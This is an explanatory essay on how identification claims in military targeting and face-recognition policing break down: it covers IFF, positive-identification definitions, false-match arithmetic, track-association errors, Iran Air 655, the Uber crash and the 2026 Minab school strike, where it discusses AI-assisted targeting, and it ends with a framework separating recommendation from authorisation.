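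The 2005 wording is easy to misread when it is applied to people. "Identifying" a person on this scale can mean seeing that he holds a rifle rather than a rake, or a handgun rather than a mobile phone. In ordinary English it means finding out who he is, which the report places one level higher. A pilot who hears that troops on the ground have "identified" a man might reasonably take this to mean that he is armed, that he is an enemy, or that he is the particular man they were looking for.

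Self and colleagues also say that telling combatants from non-combatants does not fit the hierarchy. With vehicles, each level narrows the one before, from tracked vehicle to tank to T-72. "Combatant" isn't a narrower kind of "man with a rifle" in the same way. An observer has to combine clothing, equipment, posture and other clues with knowledge of the situation, and then consider the rules of engagement before deciding whether to shoot.

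### Five separate claims

The word "identified" can therefore stand for at least five claims.

| Claim | About a vehicle | About a person | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | It is a tank | He is holding a rifle | A sharp enough image |
| Model | It is a T-72 | The rifle is an AK-47 | A sharper image, or a distinctive heat or radar signature |
| Allegiance | Its crew fights for the enemy | He belongs to the enemy's forces | Markings, coded signals, radio traffic, location |
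| Individual identity | It is the tank that fired an hour ago | He is a particular commander | Unbroken observation; a face, fingerprints or documents |
| Legal status or present role | Its crew is still fighting | He is a combatant and has not surrendered | What they are doing now, and the law that applies |

Each claim can be true while others are false or unknown. An air controller may know that a dot on the radar is a friendly aircraft without knowing its type, and a detective may know who a man is without knowing whether he has committed a crime.

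A classifier's score normally covers only one of the claims, usually kind or model. The checkpoint officer's "87%" is for "military truck", and the screen shows no figure for the other four. The chance of error also grows when a decision depends on several claims. If the officer were 90% sure of the kind, 90% sure of the allegiance given the kind, and 90% sure of the legal status given both, the chance that all three were right would be 73%.

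Better cameras mainly help with the first two claims. The others depend more on where an object came from, whom it belongs to and what people are doing with it, and some of that is not visible.

For example, if soldiers capture a T-72 and drive it back towards the front, its kind and model stay the same, but it now belongs to the other side. A classifier's label of "T-72" would still be correct, but anyone who inferred the tank's side from its model would now be wrong. The same mistake can happen without a capture, since Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s.

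Telling a rifle from a rake is different, because the question is what kind of object it is, and a better image may well settle that. But even when the object is definitely a rifle, the legal status of the person holding it is still open. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), a US military instruction on protecting civilians and civilian sites, defines a civilian as someone who is not in the military and is not taking a direct part in hostilities. By this definition, a shepherd who carries a rifle to protect his flock is a civilian, and a soldier raking leaves outside a barracks is not. An observer who treats "armed" as meaning "combatant" could therefore be wrong about both men, even with a perfect view of what they are holding.

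Suppose next that a school has moved into a former barracks. From above, the building may still look like a barracks, with long blocks around a parade ground. The 2009 instruction protected places according to their function, including schools, unless somebody used them for military purposes. A classifier trained on the shapes of buildings could label this one "barracks" with high confidence, and the label would fairly describe the architecture. Recent pictures of children in the yard would be much better evidence of how the building is used. The instruction required images used for estimating collateral damage to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed, but a school can open in less time than that.

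A soldier's status can change even faster. When he drops his weapon and raises his hands, the label "enemy soldier, 97%" is as accurate as it was a second earlier, because he is still the same man from the same army, in the same uniform. But he is now out of combat, and under the instruction, people out of combat are noncombatants. The first four claims could all be correct and an attack would still be wrong. A finding about status therefore needs a time attached, and somebody has to keep renewing it until the moment of action.

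### Why silence does not identify an enemy

Armed forces can check allegiance directly with identification friend or foe (IFF). A radio device sends a coded signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft or vehicle automatically sends back the correct coded reply. The reply is strong evidence of a friend because, in principle, only friends have the code. IFF does not depend on recognising the type of aircraft, so it works equally well when both sides fly the same type.

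A missing answer is much less informative than a correct one. An enemy aircraft won't give the right answer, but neither will an airliner without the military code, an ally with incompatible equipment, or a friend whose device is broken, switched off or set to yesterday's code. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore describes question-and-answer IFF as a way of sorting objects into friends and unknowns. Operators then need other methods, such as recognising the type of aircraft from its radar signature, to find the enemies among the unknowns.

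Suppose 200 aircraft are in an area: 180 friendly, 15 civilian and five enemy. If identification friend or foe (IFF) works for 95% of the friendly aircraft, 171 answer correctly. The 29 that don't answer are nine friendly aircraft, 15 civilian and five enemy, so only 17% of them are hostile. Clearing 171 aircraft is a good result, but firing at the other 29 would mean shooting at nearly five friendly or civilian aircraft for each enemy. IFF has no reliable answer that means "enemy", because enemies have no reason to cooperate.

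The checkpoint officer can learn even less from the lack of an IFF reply. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the US military had used IFF on aircraft since the Second World War but was only just developing it for land vehicles in 1993. Even if that technology had been ready, the lorry from the auction wouldn't have replied, because farmers don't carry military transponders.

Better identification prevents only some friendly-fire deaths. Friendly fire caused 24% of US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. The Office of Technology Assessment cites an Army analysis of 58 earlier incidents of direct fire on friendly forces, from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, which attributed 26% to misidentified targets and 45% to poor coordination. These percentages are rough, because the sample is small for three long wars and misidentification is often the last in a chain of mistakes.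 Poor coordination also makes identification harder, since soldiers who don't know where neighbouring units are have to rely more on recognising them through a gunsight.

### What "positive identification" means

US forces often require "positive identification", or PID, before an attack. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined PID as "reasonable certainty" that an object of attack, defined by its function and location, was a legitimate military target under the law of war and the rules of engagement. That definition explicitly covers legal status. It would also deal with the school in the barracks, because it includes the object's function.

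The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a later version of the same instruction, defines PID quite differently, as an identification derived from observing and analysing a target's characteristics. It lists visual recognition, electronic support systems, techniques for recognising targets that do not cooperate, IFF and "other physics-based identification techniques". The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) has the same wording, so by then it was the standard definition for the whole department. The Black Vault's archive page, *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms*, lists a further edition from May 2022.

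The 2021 definition of positive identification (PID) lists methods but not what they must establish, and it no longer includes the phrase "reasonable certainty". The listed methods are good for identifying an object's kind and model, and identification friend or foe (IFF) can confirm a friend. Visual recognition could in principle include recognizing a face or seeing raised hands, but the definition doesn't require anyone to look for them. PID therefore doesn't include individual identity or legal status, although the rules for a particular operation may add them.

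The dictionary's entry for positive identification is odd even by the dictionary's own standards. Under its guidance, drafters should describe what a term is and leave out how or why people use it, but this entry is mostly about how people use the term.

The change may have had a sensible purpose, because separating identification from the legal judgement lets a sensor operator report what the evidence shows without appearing to rule on whether an attack is lawful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also made combatant commands responsible for setting their own PID procedures and requirements, so the commands can supply the missing standard. The 2015 glossary defines a related term, combat identification, as characterising detected objects accurately enough "to support an engagement decision". That characterisation can cover whatever the decision needs, including status.

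But the two meanings of PID are easy to confuse. An operator who says "I have PID" may mean "my sensors show a T-72", while a commander who learned the 2009 definition may hear "this is a lawful target". If so, nobody has checked whether the crew is surrendering, and each thinks the other has. A safer report would state the claim and the evidence, such as "T-72 by thermal camera, no reply to IFF, crew's status unknown". How the commander should act when the crew's status is unknown is a separate question, and the law has its own presumptions for cases of doubt.

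### One face or a million

Individual identity matters most when the object is a person. Face-recognition software deals with it in two ways. One-to-one verification compares a face with a single stored picture, as when a passport gate checks a traveller against the passport photograph. One-to-many search compares a face with every picture in a database to find out who the person might be. The 2005 Army scale describes only one-to-many search, as picking out a particular person from a crowd of "n" people.

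The software gives each pair of pictures a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. The score isn't the probability that the pictures show the same person. The reliability of a match depends heavily on how many comparisons the software has made.

Suppose that two different people's pictures have a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. For a database of N people that doesn't include the person in the picture, the average number of false matches is N divided by a million, and the chance of at least one is

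1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N.

| People in the database | Average false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | more than 99.99% |

Every row uses the same software and threshold. A false match rate that is excellent for a passport gate would produce about ten wrong names each time the police searched a database of ten million. To reduce the chance of a false match in that search to 1%, the rate for each comparison would have to fall to one in a billion. Operators can achieve that by raising the threshold, but the system would then miss more true matches.

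The calculation treats every pair of strangers as equally likely to match, which makes the software look more accurate than it is. Brothers are more likely than strangers to be mistaken for each other. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition algorithms, reported that many algorithms had false match rates 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces in one-to-one comparisons. For someone in a group with ten times the average rate, the overall average greatly understates the risk of a false match.

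NIST also found in 2018 that the best algorithms failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches of a database of 12 million people, compared with 4% for the best algorithm in 2014. Newer algorithms have probably improved on this. The 0.2% is a rate of misses, measured with good portrait photographs of people who were in the database, so it doesn't mean that police searches are 99.8% accurate. Police often start with a frame from a shop or bank camera, and have no guarantee that the culprit is in the database. If he isn't, every name the search returns is wrong. Some systems make this harder to notice by returning the closest few faces however low their scores.

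Suppose again that the database holds a million people and the false match rate is one in a million. If the culprit is among them, a search will nearly always return him, but it will also return an average of one innocent person. If it returns two equally good matches, a detective who arrests one of them will be wrong half the time.

### An arrest in Kentucky

In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face-recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He is suing the detective for false arrest and malicious prosecution. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) summarises his complaint, in which he alleges that under the police department's policy a match is only an investigative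 lead and cannot establish a suspect's identity on its own. He also alleges that the detective relied solely on the match and failed to verify who he was.

In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime, and that the detective did not have immunity at this stage. No court has decided whether the detective did what Osorio alleges. If the complaint is right, the policy already contained the correct distinction, but it had no effect on what happened.

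The judge's phrase also overstates what the software can show. A face match supports, at most, the claim that two pictures show the same person, not that anyone has committed a crime. Even a correct match would have shown only that Osorio was in front of the bank's camera, and the police would still have needed evidence that he presented the cheque and knew it was fraudulent.

Other people have been wrongly arrested after facial recognition searches. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, 50, at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was looking after four young children. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent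 years. That count covers only known cases, and it can't be turned into an error rate without the number of searches or of arrests that followed them. It may also omit people who were wrongly arrested but never learned that software had flagged them.

### What corroboration adds

Supporters of police face recognition can reply that these are failures of detective work, and that a good system with proper corroboration would help innocent people as well as the police. The arithmetic supports them, as long as the corroborating evidence doesn't also rely on facial resemblance.

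Suppose that, in the same database of a million people, phone records would place one innocent person in 1,000 near the bank at the right time. The records alone would leave about 1,000 innocent people under suspicion along with the culprit, while the face search alone leaves an average of one innocent person. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, using both leaves an innocent person under suspicion in only about one search in 1,000. The phone records are just as useful when the culprit isn't in the database, because they would clear 999 out of every 1,000 people the search wrongly picked out. A detective who treats the match as a lead and checks it against the records can therefore do far better than one who has only the match or only the records.

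Looking at the two photographs and agreeing that they are alike adds much less. The software chose that person out of a million because the faces were alike, so a false match will often convince a detective too. Showing the photograph to a witness also adds much less, because the witness may well pick out the look-alike. A larger database makes this worse, since it is more likely to contain somebody who closely resembles the culprit.

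Corroboration is useful only if it can distinguish the suspect from a look-alike. A fingerprint on the cheque, the account that received the money or a record of where the suspect was could do this. Osorio's whereabouts were enough to get the charges dropped, and a detective could have asked about them before arresting him.

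## Attaching a label to the right object and keeping it there

Corroboration works only if both pieces of evidence concern the same object. Suppose a drone took an excellent photograph of an enemy army truck ten minutes ago, a few miles up the road, and the checkpoint officer now has it. The truck at the barrier may be a different one, or it may be the same truck, abandoned by the soldiers and now driven by a farmer. Either way, the label "enemy truck" was correct when the photograph was taken but is wrong for the vehicle the officer is about to stop.

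### How software follows an object

A camera or radar produces separate detections, often several a second, and software has to work out which ones come from the same object. It records the detections it treats as one moving object in a track. For each track, the software predicts where the object should appear next, compares that prediction with the new detections and adds the best fit. Engineers call this data association. Any label, photograph or IFF reply already attached to the track stays attached as new detections are added.

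Association is easy when objects are much farther apart than the distance they move between frames. A lorry at 60 km/h covers about 17 metres a second, so a camera recording ten frames a second captures it less than two metres from its last position. If the lorry goes behind a warehouse for six seconds, it travels 100 metres unseen. When two lorries go behind the warehouse and two come out, the software may have only speed and timing to tell them apart.

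Suppose guards up the road have inspected both lorries. They are 95% sure that the first is military and 95% sure that the second is not. If q is the chance that the "military" label is still on the lorry it came from, the chance that the lorry with this label is military is

0.95q + 0.05(1 − q).

This is 95% if the software has certainly kept the two apart, 86% if q is 0.9, and 50% if the software can do no better than guess. A display that carries the label along unchanged shows 95% in all three cases. Calibrating the original judgement better wouldn't help, because the guards' 95% was accurate when they gave it.

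### Four problems in combat identification

*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) describes a way to track such doubts. Farrell, an engineer at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, focuses on targets beyond the horizon, where good pictures are scarce and often late. His method addresses four problems.

| Problem | Example | What the method does |
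|---|---|---|
| Uncertain evidence | A radar signal that fits both military jets and military helicopters | Gives belief to the pair without dividing it between them |
| Doubtful association | A photograph that could show either of two boats | Keeps both possibilities open for both boats |
| Conflict | Two sources that cannot both be right | Records how much they disagree |
| Unlisted possibilities | A vessel of a type missing from the library | Allows belief in "none of these" |

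The method distributes one unit of belief over *sets* of possibilities. With no evidence about three types of ship, a conventional calculation would often start by giving each type 33%, which can be mistaken for a finding. Farrell's method starts by giving all the belief to the set of three, meaning that the ship is one of these types but there is no basis for saying which. Evidence can then shift belief to sets as broad or as narrow as the sensor data supports. If 90% of an estimated speed range fits aeroplanes and 10% fits missiles, 0.9 of the belief goes to the set of all aeroplanes, civil and military.

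The software uses one of two rules to combine two pieces of evidence. When both pieces clearly belong to the same object, it multiplies their beliefs and keeps only the possibilities that both allow, which narrows the answer. When it is unclear which piece belongs to which object, the software multiplies the beliefs and keeps every possibility that either allows, which widens the answer. Using the first rule on evidence from two different objects can therefore produce a precise answer that describes neither object.

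### The two doctors

Farrell uses a well-known puzzle to explain conflict. A patient with headaches sees two doctors. The first thinks that migraine is 99% likely and a stroke 1% likely. The second thinks that allergies are 99% likely and a stroke 1% likely. Multiplying their opinions gives four combinations:

| First doctor | Second doctor | Product | Diagnosis that both allow |
|---|---|---|---|
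| Migraine, 0.99 | Allergies, 0.99 | 0.9801 | None |
| Migraine, 0.99 | Stroke, 0.01 | 0.0099 | None |
| Stroke, 0.01 | Allergies, 0.99 | 0.0099 | None |
| Stroke, 0.01 | Stroke, 0.01 | 0.0001 | Stroke |

Two standard methods, Bayesian inference and Dempster–Shafer combination, discard the first three rows and rescale what remains to add up to one. The result is 0.0001 / 0.0001, or 100%, for a stroke, which both doctors thought very unlikely. Farrell's open-world rule leaves the stroke at 0.01%, without rescaling, and assigns the other 99.99% to "none of the listed diagnoses".

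The example is a little unfair to the standard methods, because much of the absurdity comes from each doctor giving the other's favourite diagnosis a probability of zero. If each had given it 0.1%, taken from their own favourite, the same multiplication and rescaling would put migraine and allergies at about 48% each and a stroke at about 5%. A careful Bayesian would say that the doctors should never have used zeros. Farrell can reply that real classifiers give zeros all the time, since a type of vessel missing from the list gets no probability.

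One of the doctors may be wrong, or the clinic may have mixed up two patients' files, in which case both could be right. It is therefore also a stretch to read the 99.99% as a disease that neither doctor considered. When sources conflict sharply about a target, that is often a reason to check whether they were looking at the same object.

Farrell's last step also brings back the problem, because it turns beliefs into probabilities for a decision by dividing each belief by one minus the amount in conflict. For the patient, this is 0.0001 / (1 − 0.9999), so the probability of a stroke is again 100%. The open-world rule therefore protects only a user who can see the amount of conflict as well as the final probability. Farrell wants decision aids to convey ignorance, but he specifies the rescaled probability as the output for the operator.

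### Two boats that cross

Farrell's second example concerns two tracks that cross. He leaves the target types abstract, but they could be an enemy patrol boat and a civilian ferry. Before the boats meet, the evidence for the first is 0.9 patrol boat and 0.1 ferry, and for the second it is the reverse. They then pass so close together that the radar data don't show which is which when they separate.

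According to Farrell, armed forces have traditionally handled this either by marking both boats "unknown", which discards the knowledge that one is probably a patrol boat and the other probably a ferry, or by leaving both labels alone, which gives each label a 50% chance of being on the wrong boat. Farrell instead applies the widening rule, because each of the two old sets of evidence belongs to one of the boats, but nobody knows which.

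| First set of evidence | Second set of evidence | Product | What either boat could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol boat, 0.9 | Patrol boat, 0.1 | 0.09 | Patrol boat |
| Patrol boat, 0.9 | Ferry, 0.9 | 0.81 | Patrol boat or ferry |
| Ferry, 0.1 | Patrol boat, 0.1 | 0.01 | Patrol boat or ferry |
| Ferry, 0.1 | Ferry, 0.9 | 0.09 | Ferry |

The two middle rows add up to 0.82. Splitting this equally and adding 0.09 gives 0.5 for each type, so each boat goes from being 90% likely to be one type to being equally likely to be either. The software should then report a broader category covering both, such as "surface vessel". Neither boat can keep its old identity, even though no sensor has made a mistake and neither boat has changed.

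Suppose a new picture, clearly of the second boat, again supports "ferry" at 0.9. Both pieces of evidence are now about the same boat, so the narrowing rule applies. It gives 0.819 to ferry, 0.091 to patrol boat and 0.09 to conflict. After rescaling, support for ferry returns to 90%.

Farrell adds that once one boat turns out to be civilian, the operator can deduce that the other must be the adversary. He calls this a powerful deduction that would shorten targeting decisions, but he works out the numbers only for the boat in the new picture. That picture raises from 50% to 82% the chance that the labels stayed with the right boats rather than being swapped. The probability that the other boat is a patrol boat is then 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 76%, which is too low to conclude that it "must" be the adversary. Nobody has looked at that boat since the crossing, and a third vessel in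 the area would weaken the deduction further.

### Evidence that arrives late

A picture can show the right object and still be out of date when it reaches the operator. In Farrell's example, a camera photographs something at minute 70, but the image arrives at minute 150. The software looks up which tracks were separate from all others at minute 70 and finds three, A, B and D. The image's location fits only A. But A and B became indistinguishable at minute 140, so the software can't attach the photograph to whatever now carries the label A. Instead, it adds the photograph to A's earlier evidence and then applies the widening rule to A and B together, which also changes the estimate for B, even though B wasn't photographed.

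To keep a label on the right object, the software has to record when tracks were too close to tell apart. Farrell's test compares their positions and velocities, allowing for sensor error. It merges two tracks when their statistical distance falls below 10.645 and separates them again only above 12.592, so that a pair near the limit doesn't keep merging and separating. Without this record, an operator could see strong evidence of an enemy on a track that has since become indistinguishable from a civilian one, and have no reason to doubt it.

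Farrell also wants software to join a new track to one that has disappeared, if the movement and other evidence fit. The new track can then inherit the old one's point of origin, pattern of life and presumed intent. This is useful if the match is right, but a wrong match attaches one object's record to another, and the officer sees a long, detailed history that makes the identification look stronger.

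When the evidence is too weak to support a specific type, the method reports a more general one. In one calculation with real evidence about speed, altitude and allegiance, 19 of 754 possible types remained. Moving up one level reduced these to two categories with no loss of information. Moving up another level would have left one category but lost too much information, so the software reported two. The article shows that the calculations are practical, but it doesn't test whether officers who use the method shoot at fewer wrong targets.

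### A ten-second delay

Experiments with people have tested a simpler kind of stale information. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) had 24 volunteer staff and students, many from local universities, play a soldier guarding a checkpoint in a modified computer game. Figures walked into view one at a time, and the player had to shoot enemies and spare friends. The two sides differed in weapon, uniform, walk and whether the rifle was raised.

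Each volunteer played under three conditions: without an aid, with an IFF device on the rifle, and with a hand-held map. The IFF device lit up blue when the player aimed at a friend and stayed dark otherwise. The map showed every friendly soldier as a blue dot. Both aids cut the rate at which players shot friends and raised the rate at which they shot enemies. The two aids did about equally well.

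A second experiment, also with 24 volunteers, used only the map. Bryant and Smith discarded one person's data for poor overall performance. The dots were up to date in the first block of trials and ten seconds old in the second, but players didn't know about the delay. In the third block the delay remained, and the experimenters told the players about it. The last block showed live positions again.

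Players hit more than 90% of enemies in every block, but the delay made them shoot significantly more friends. The warning made no detectable difference (p = 0.82, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 82% of the time). When the live map returned, wrongful shooting fell back to about its original level, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the increase. Bryant and Smith give the rates of wrongful shooting only in bar charts, which show rates below 16% in the first experiment and below 30% in the second.

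It makes sense that a warning would do little, because knowing that a dot is ten seconds old doesn't tell the player which way the soldier went. At walking pace he covers about 14 metres in that time, so a friend could come into view where the map showed nobody. Bryant and Smith note that the systems then in use typically lagged by several minutes. A walking soldier can go 400 metres in five minutes.

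The result on warnings is less secure than the result on delay. The warned block always came after the unwarned one, so players may have noticed the lag or settled into a habit before they were warned. The instructions also stressed the urgency of stopping enemies, because players in earlier trials had been too cautious. The game had no civilians, so a missing dot or a dark IFF light meant "enemy" when the equipment was live, but it would be much weaker evidence of an enemy outside the game.

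### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought it was an F-14 fighter diving towards them. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's recorded data that the airliner had been climbing and sending a civilian transponder code.

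One reason for the mistake was an IFF reply. An operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but the recordings contained no such code from the airliner. Fogarty's investigators thought the code had probably come from another aircraft. To question a target, the operator had to place an electronic window over it, and this window didn't follow the target automatically. He had placed it over Bandar Abbas as the airliner left and kept it there for about 90 seconds. A military aircraft still at the airport could have replied during that time, and its reply would have appeared to belong to the airliner.

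The airliner's track number also changed. The *Vincennes* first called it 4474, while a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, called it 4131. The ships' data link correctly merged the two tracks and kept 4131, but anyone who had memorised 4474 now had the wrong number for the airliner. According to later accounts, the system gave 4474 to a distant US Navy attack aircraft that was descending. If the captain then asked what 4474 was doing, he could have received an accurate report about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

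Fogarty's investigators instead blamed the false reports of a descent on stress and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack that the crew expected. Both explanations could be partly right, since a crew expecting an attack has little reason to question a report that the aircraft is coming down. The reused number is easier to fix, because designers can keep old numbers out of use for a while or show an alert when a number that someone has recently asked about is reassigned.

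### The Uber test car

Association can also fail when software discards a history it should have kept. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed how the software had detected and classified her. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the lidar, a laser scanner, detected her soon after.

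| Seconds before impact | Label from the lidar | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between none and straight along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Straight along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

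Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated Herzberg as a new object, which had no speed in its calculations. Had it kept the positions, it could have worked out that something was moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane, even without knowing what it was. At 1.4 metres a second, an ordinary walking pace, a person covers about seven metres in five seconds, roughly the width of two lanes.

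The change to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact was arguably an improvement, because there was a bicycle, but it reset the prediction to "not moving". Even a stable "bicycle" label might have produced the wrong path, because the software predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lanes. Uber had also not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. At 44 miles an hour, the car travels about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, which is ample room to stop. When the software detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, the car was less than 25 metres away.

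The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management. The tracking fault was one of several failures that led to the crash, and Uber later fixed it by changing the software so that an object keeps its past positions when its label changes.

### The school in Minab

A building's label can go out of date even though the building doesn't move. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Citing UN and Iranian officials, Livingstone (2026) reports a toll of at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. Other counts range from 157, which EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human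 Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to a UN mission, to at least 175 in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

The Pentagon had still not published its investigation in late October. Lawmakers had demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and the Associated Press (2026) noted the same month that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame. Most of what is publicly known about the investigation therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters, often anonymously.

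On the old data, their accounts largely agree. The preliminary inquiry, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), found that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated data provided by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The United States was attacking an adjacent base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the school building had once been part of it. The change had been visible for years:

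| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A wall appeared between the school and the naval compound |
| 2018 | Commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch |
| 2019 | A US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a separate system |
| February 2026 | Central Command used the outdated data for the strike |

The images and the analyst's note come from US media reports summarised in Chinese in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). So somebody in the US government knew that the building had changed, but the analyst's system was not connected to the main military intelligence database, and the target's entry stayed the same.

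"Military compound" was presumably an accurate label for the whole site before the wall was built. The wall divided the site in two, but both parts kept the label. This resembles Farrell's crossing boats, except that here one new look at the site could have resolved the confusion. An image recent enough to satisfy the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 instruction would have shown the changes.

It is less clear why nobody took that look or acted on it. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) said in March that investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command. One possible reason for the neglect is that the DIA had concentrated more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy. Three sources later told CNN of repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US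 ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they believed that bypassing this step contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, the problem was more than a missing note, because people knew that the data as a whole might be unreliable. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such data was a failure to take all feasible precautions.

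### What AI did at Minab

AI's role is much more disputed. In March The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. It added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A week later, Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarised a Semafor report whose sources, including former military officials, blamed people for overlooking clear signs of a school.

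Later reports gave software a larger role. Bloomberg, as cited by EconoTimes, reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. According to US reports summarised by 凤凰网, Pentagon investigators listed excessive reliance on AI, poor intelligence and old images among the causes. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence behind a target. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

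These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Maven could have recommended the site because a database listed it as military, without any image classifier mistaking a school for a barracks. In that case, a person would have made the original error, the software would have passed it on, and staff would have trusted the software to catch it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this total doesn't show how the school came to be attacked. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, that leaves open where the target came from and what the person who approved it had seen.

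The best-supported criticism of the software is therefore that people misunderstood who was checking the data. Staff who expected Maven to flag outdated entries had a reason to check less carefully themselves, while Palantir considered those checks someone else's job. A Maven recommendation could then have looked like new confirmation of the old label, even if it was based on the same database entry.

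Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares each target's listed use with recent images could well have flagged a football pitch inside a supposed naval base. But an analyst had already noticed the changes in 2019, and an automated warning would have been just as useless if it had gone into a system the strike's planners never saw.

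## Recommendation, approval and the authority to act

Even if the checkpoint software is right about the truck, its crew and the best response, the duty officer needs permission to use force. If the officer's orders are to watch the road and report, firing would violate those orders.

### From proposal to action

There are four steps between the words on the screen and a shot on the road, although one person may take several of them within a second.

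| Term | Meaning | At the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | An output that proposes an action and leaves the choice to someone else | "Stop by force" appears on the screen |
| Decision | Someone settles on an action | The officer makes up their mind to fire |
| Authorisation | Someone entitled to permit the action permits it | Headquarters agrees by radio, or agreed last week in standing orders |
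| Execution | Someone or something carries out the action | A soldier fires, or a motor lowers the barrier |

Authorisation can come before or after the decision to act. Standing orders authorise a kind of action before any truck has appeared. An officer can decide to fire, ask headquarters for permission and be refused, or get permission and then decide not to fire after noticing a child in the cab. "Approval" can mean a decision, an authorisation or both. If a sentry presses the "approve" button while the officer is outside, the sentry has made a decision but may have had no right to authorise anything.

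*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) describes authority in similar terms for research that people and AI systems do together. Authority belongs to whoever is allowed to turn a recommendation into a consequential decision or action, and it is specific to each action. For example, an AI agent acting as a critic may find a serious flaw in an experiment but have no power to stop it. The US analyst who noticed the changes at the Minab school in 2019 was perhaps in a similar position, able to record a problem but not to correct the target's entry.

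Formal authority can also differ from influence. Suppose 400 vehicles pass the checkpoint in a day, the software flags six, and the officer stops four of those. The officer made every decision to use force, but the software's threshold let the other 394 vehicles pass without further review. As Zheng and colleagues point out, whoever controls which options people see can shape a decision without having the final say. Conversely, an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen has full formal authority but hardly any influence.

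### What a grant of authority contains

A usable permission has to settle several matters in advance. For the checkpoint, it might look like this:

| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor | Who gives the permission, and are they entitled to? | The battalion commander, under the rules of engagement |
| Holder | Who may use it? | Whoever is on duty as checkpoint officer |
| Action | What may they do? | Lower the barrier, fire warning shots, disable a vehicle |
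| Limits | Where, against what and on what conditions? | On this road, against vehicles that ignore a warning |
| Duration | When does it start and lapse? | From 18:00 to 06:00 |
| Withdrawal | Who can end it early, and how? | The commander, by radio |
| Answerability | Who must account for the result? | The officer for the shot, the commander for the order |

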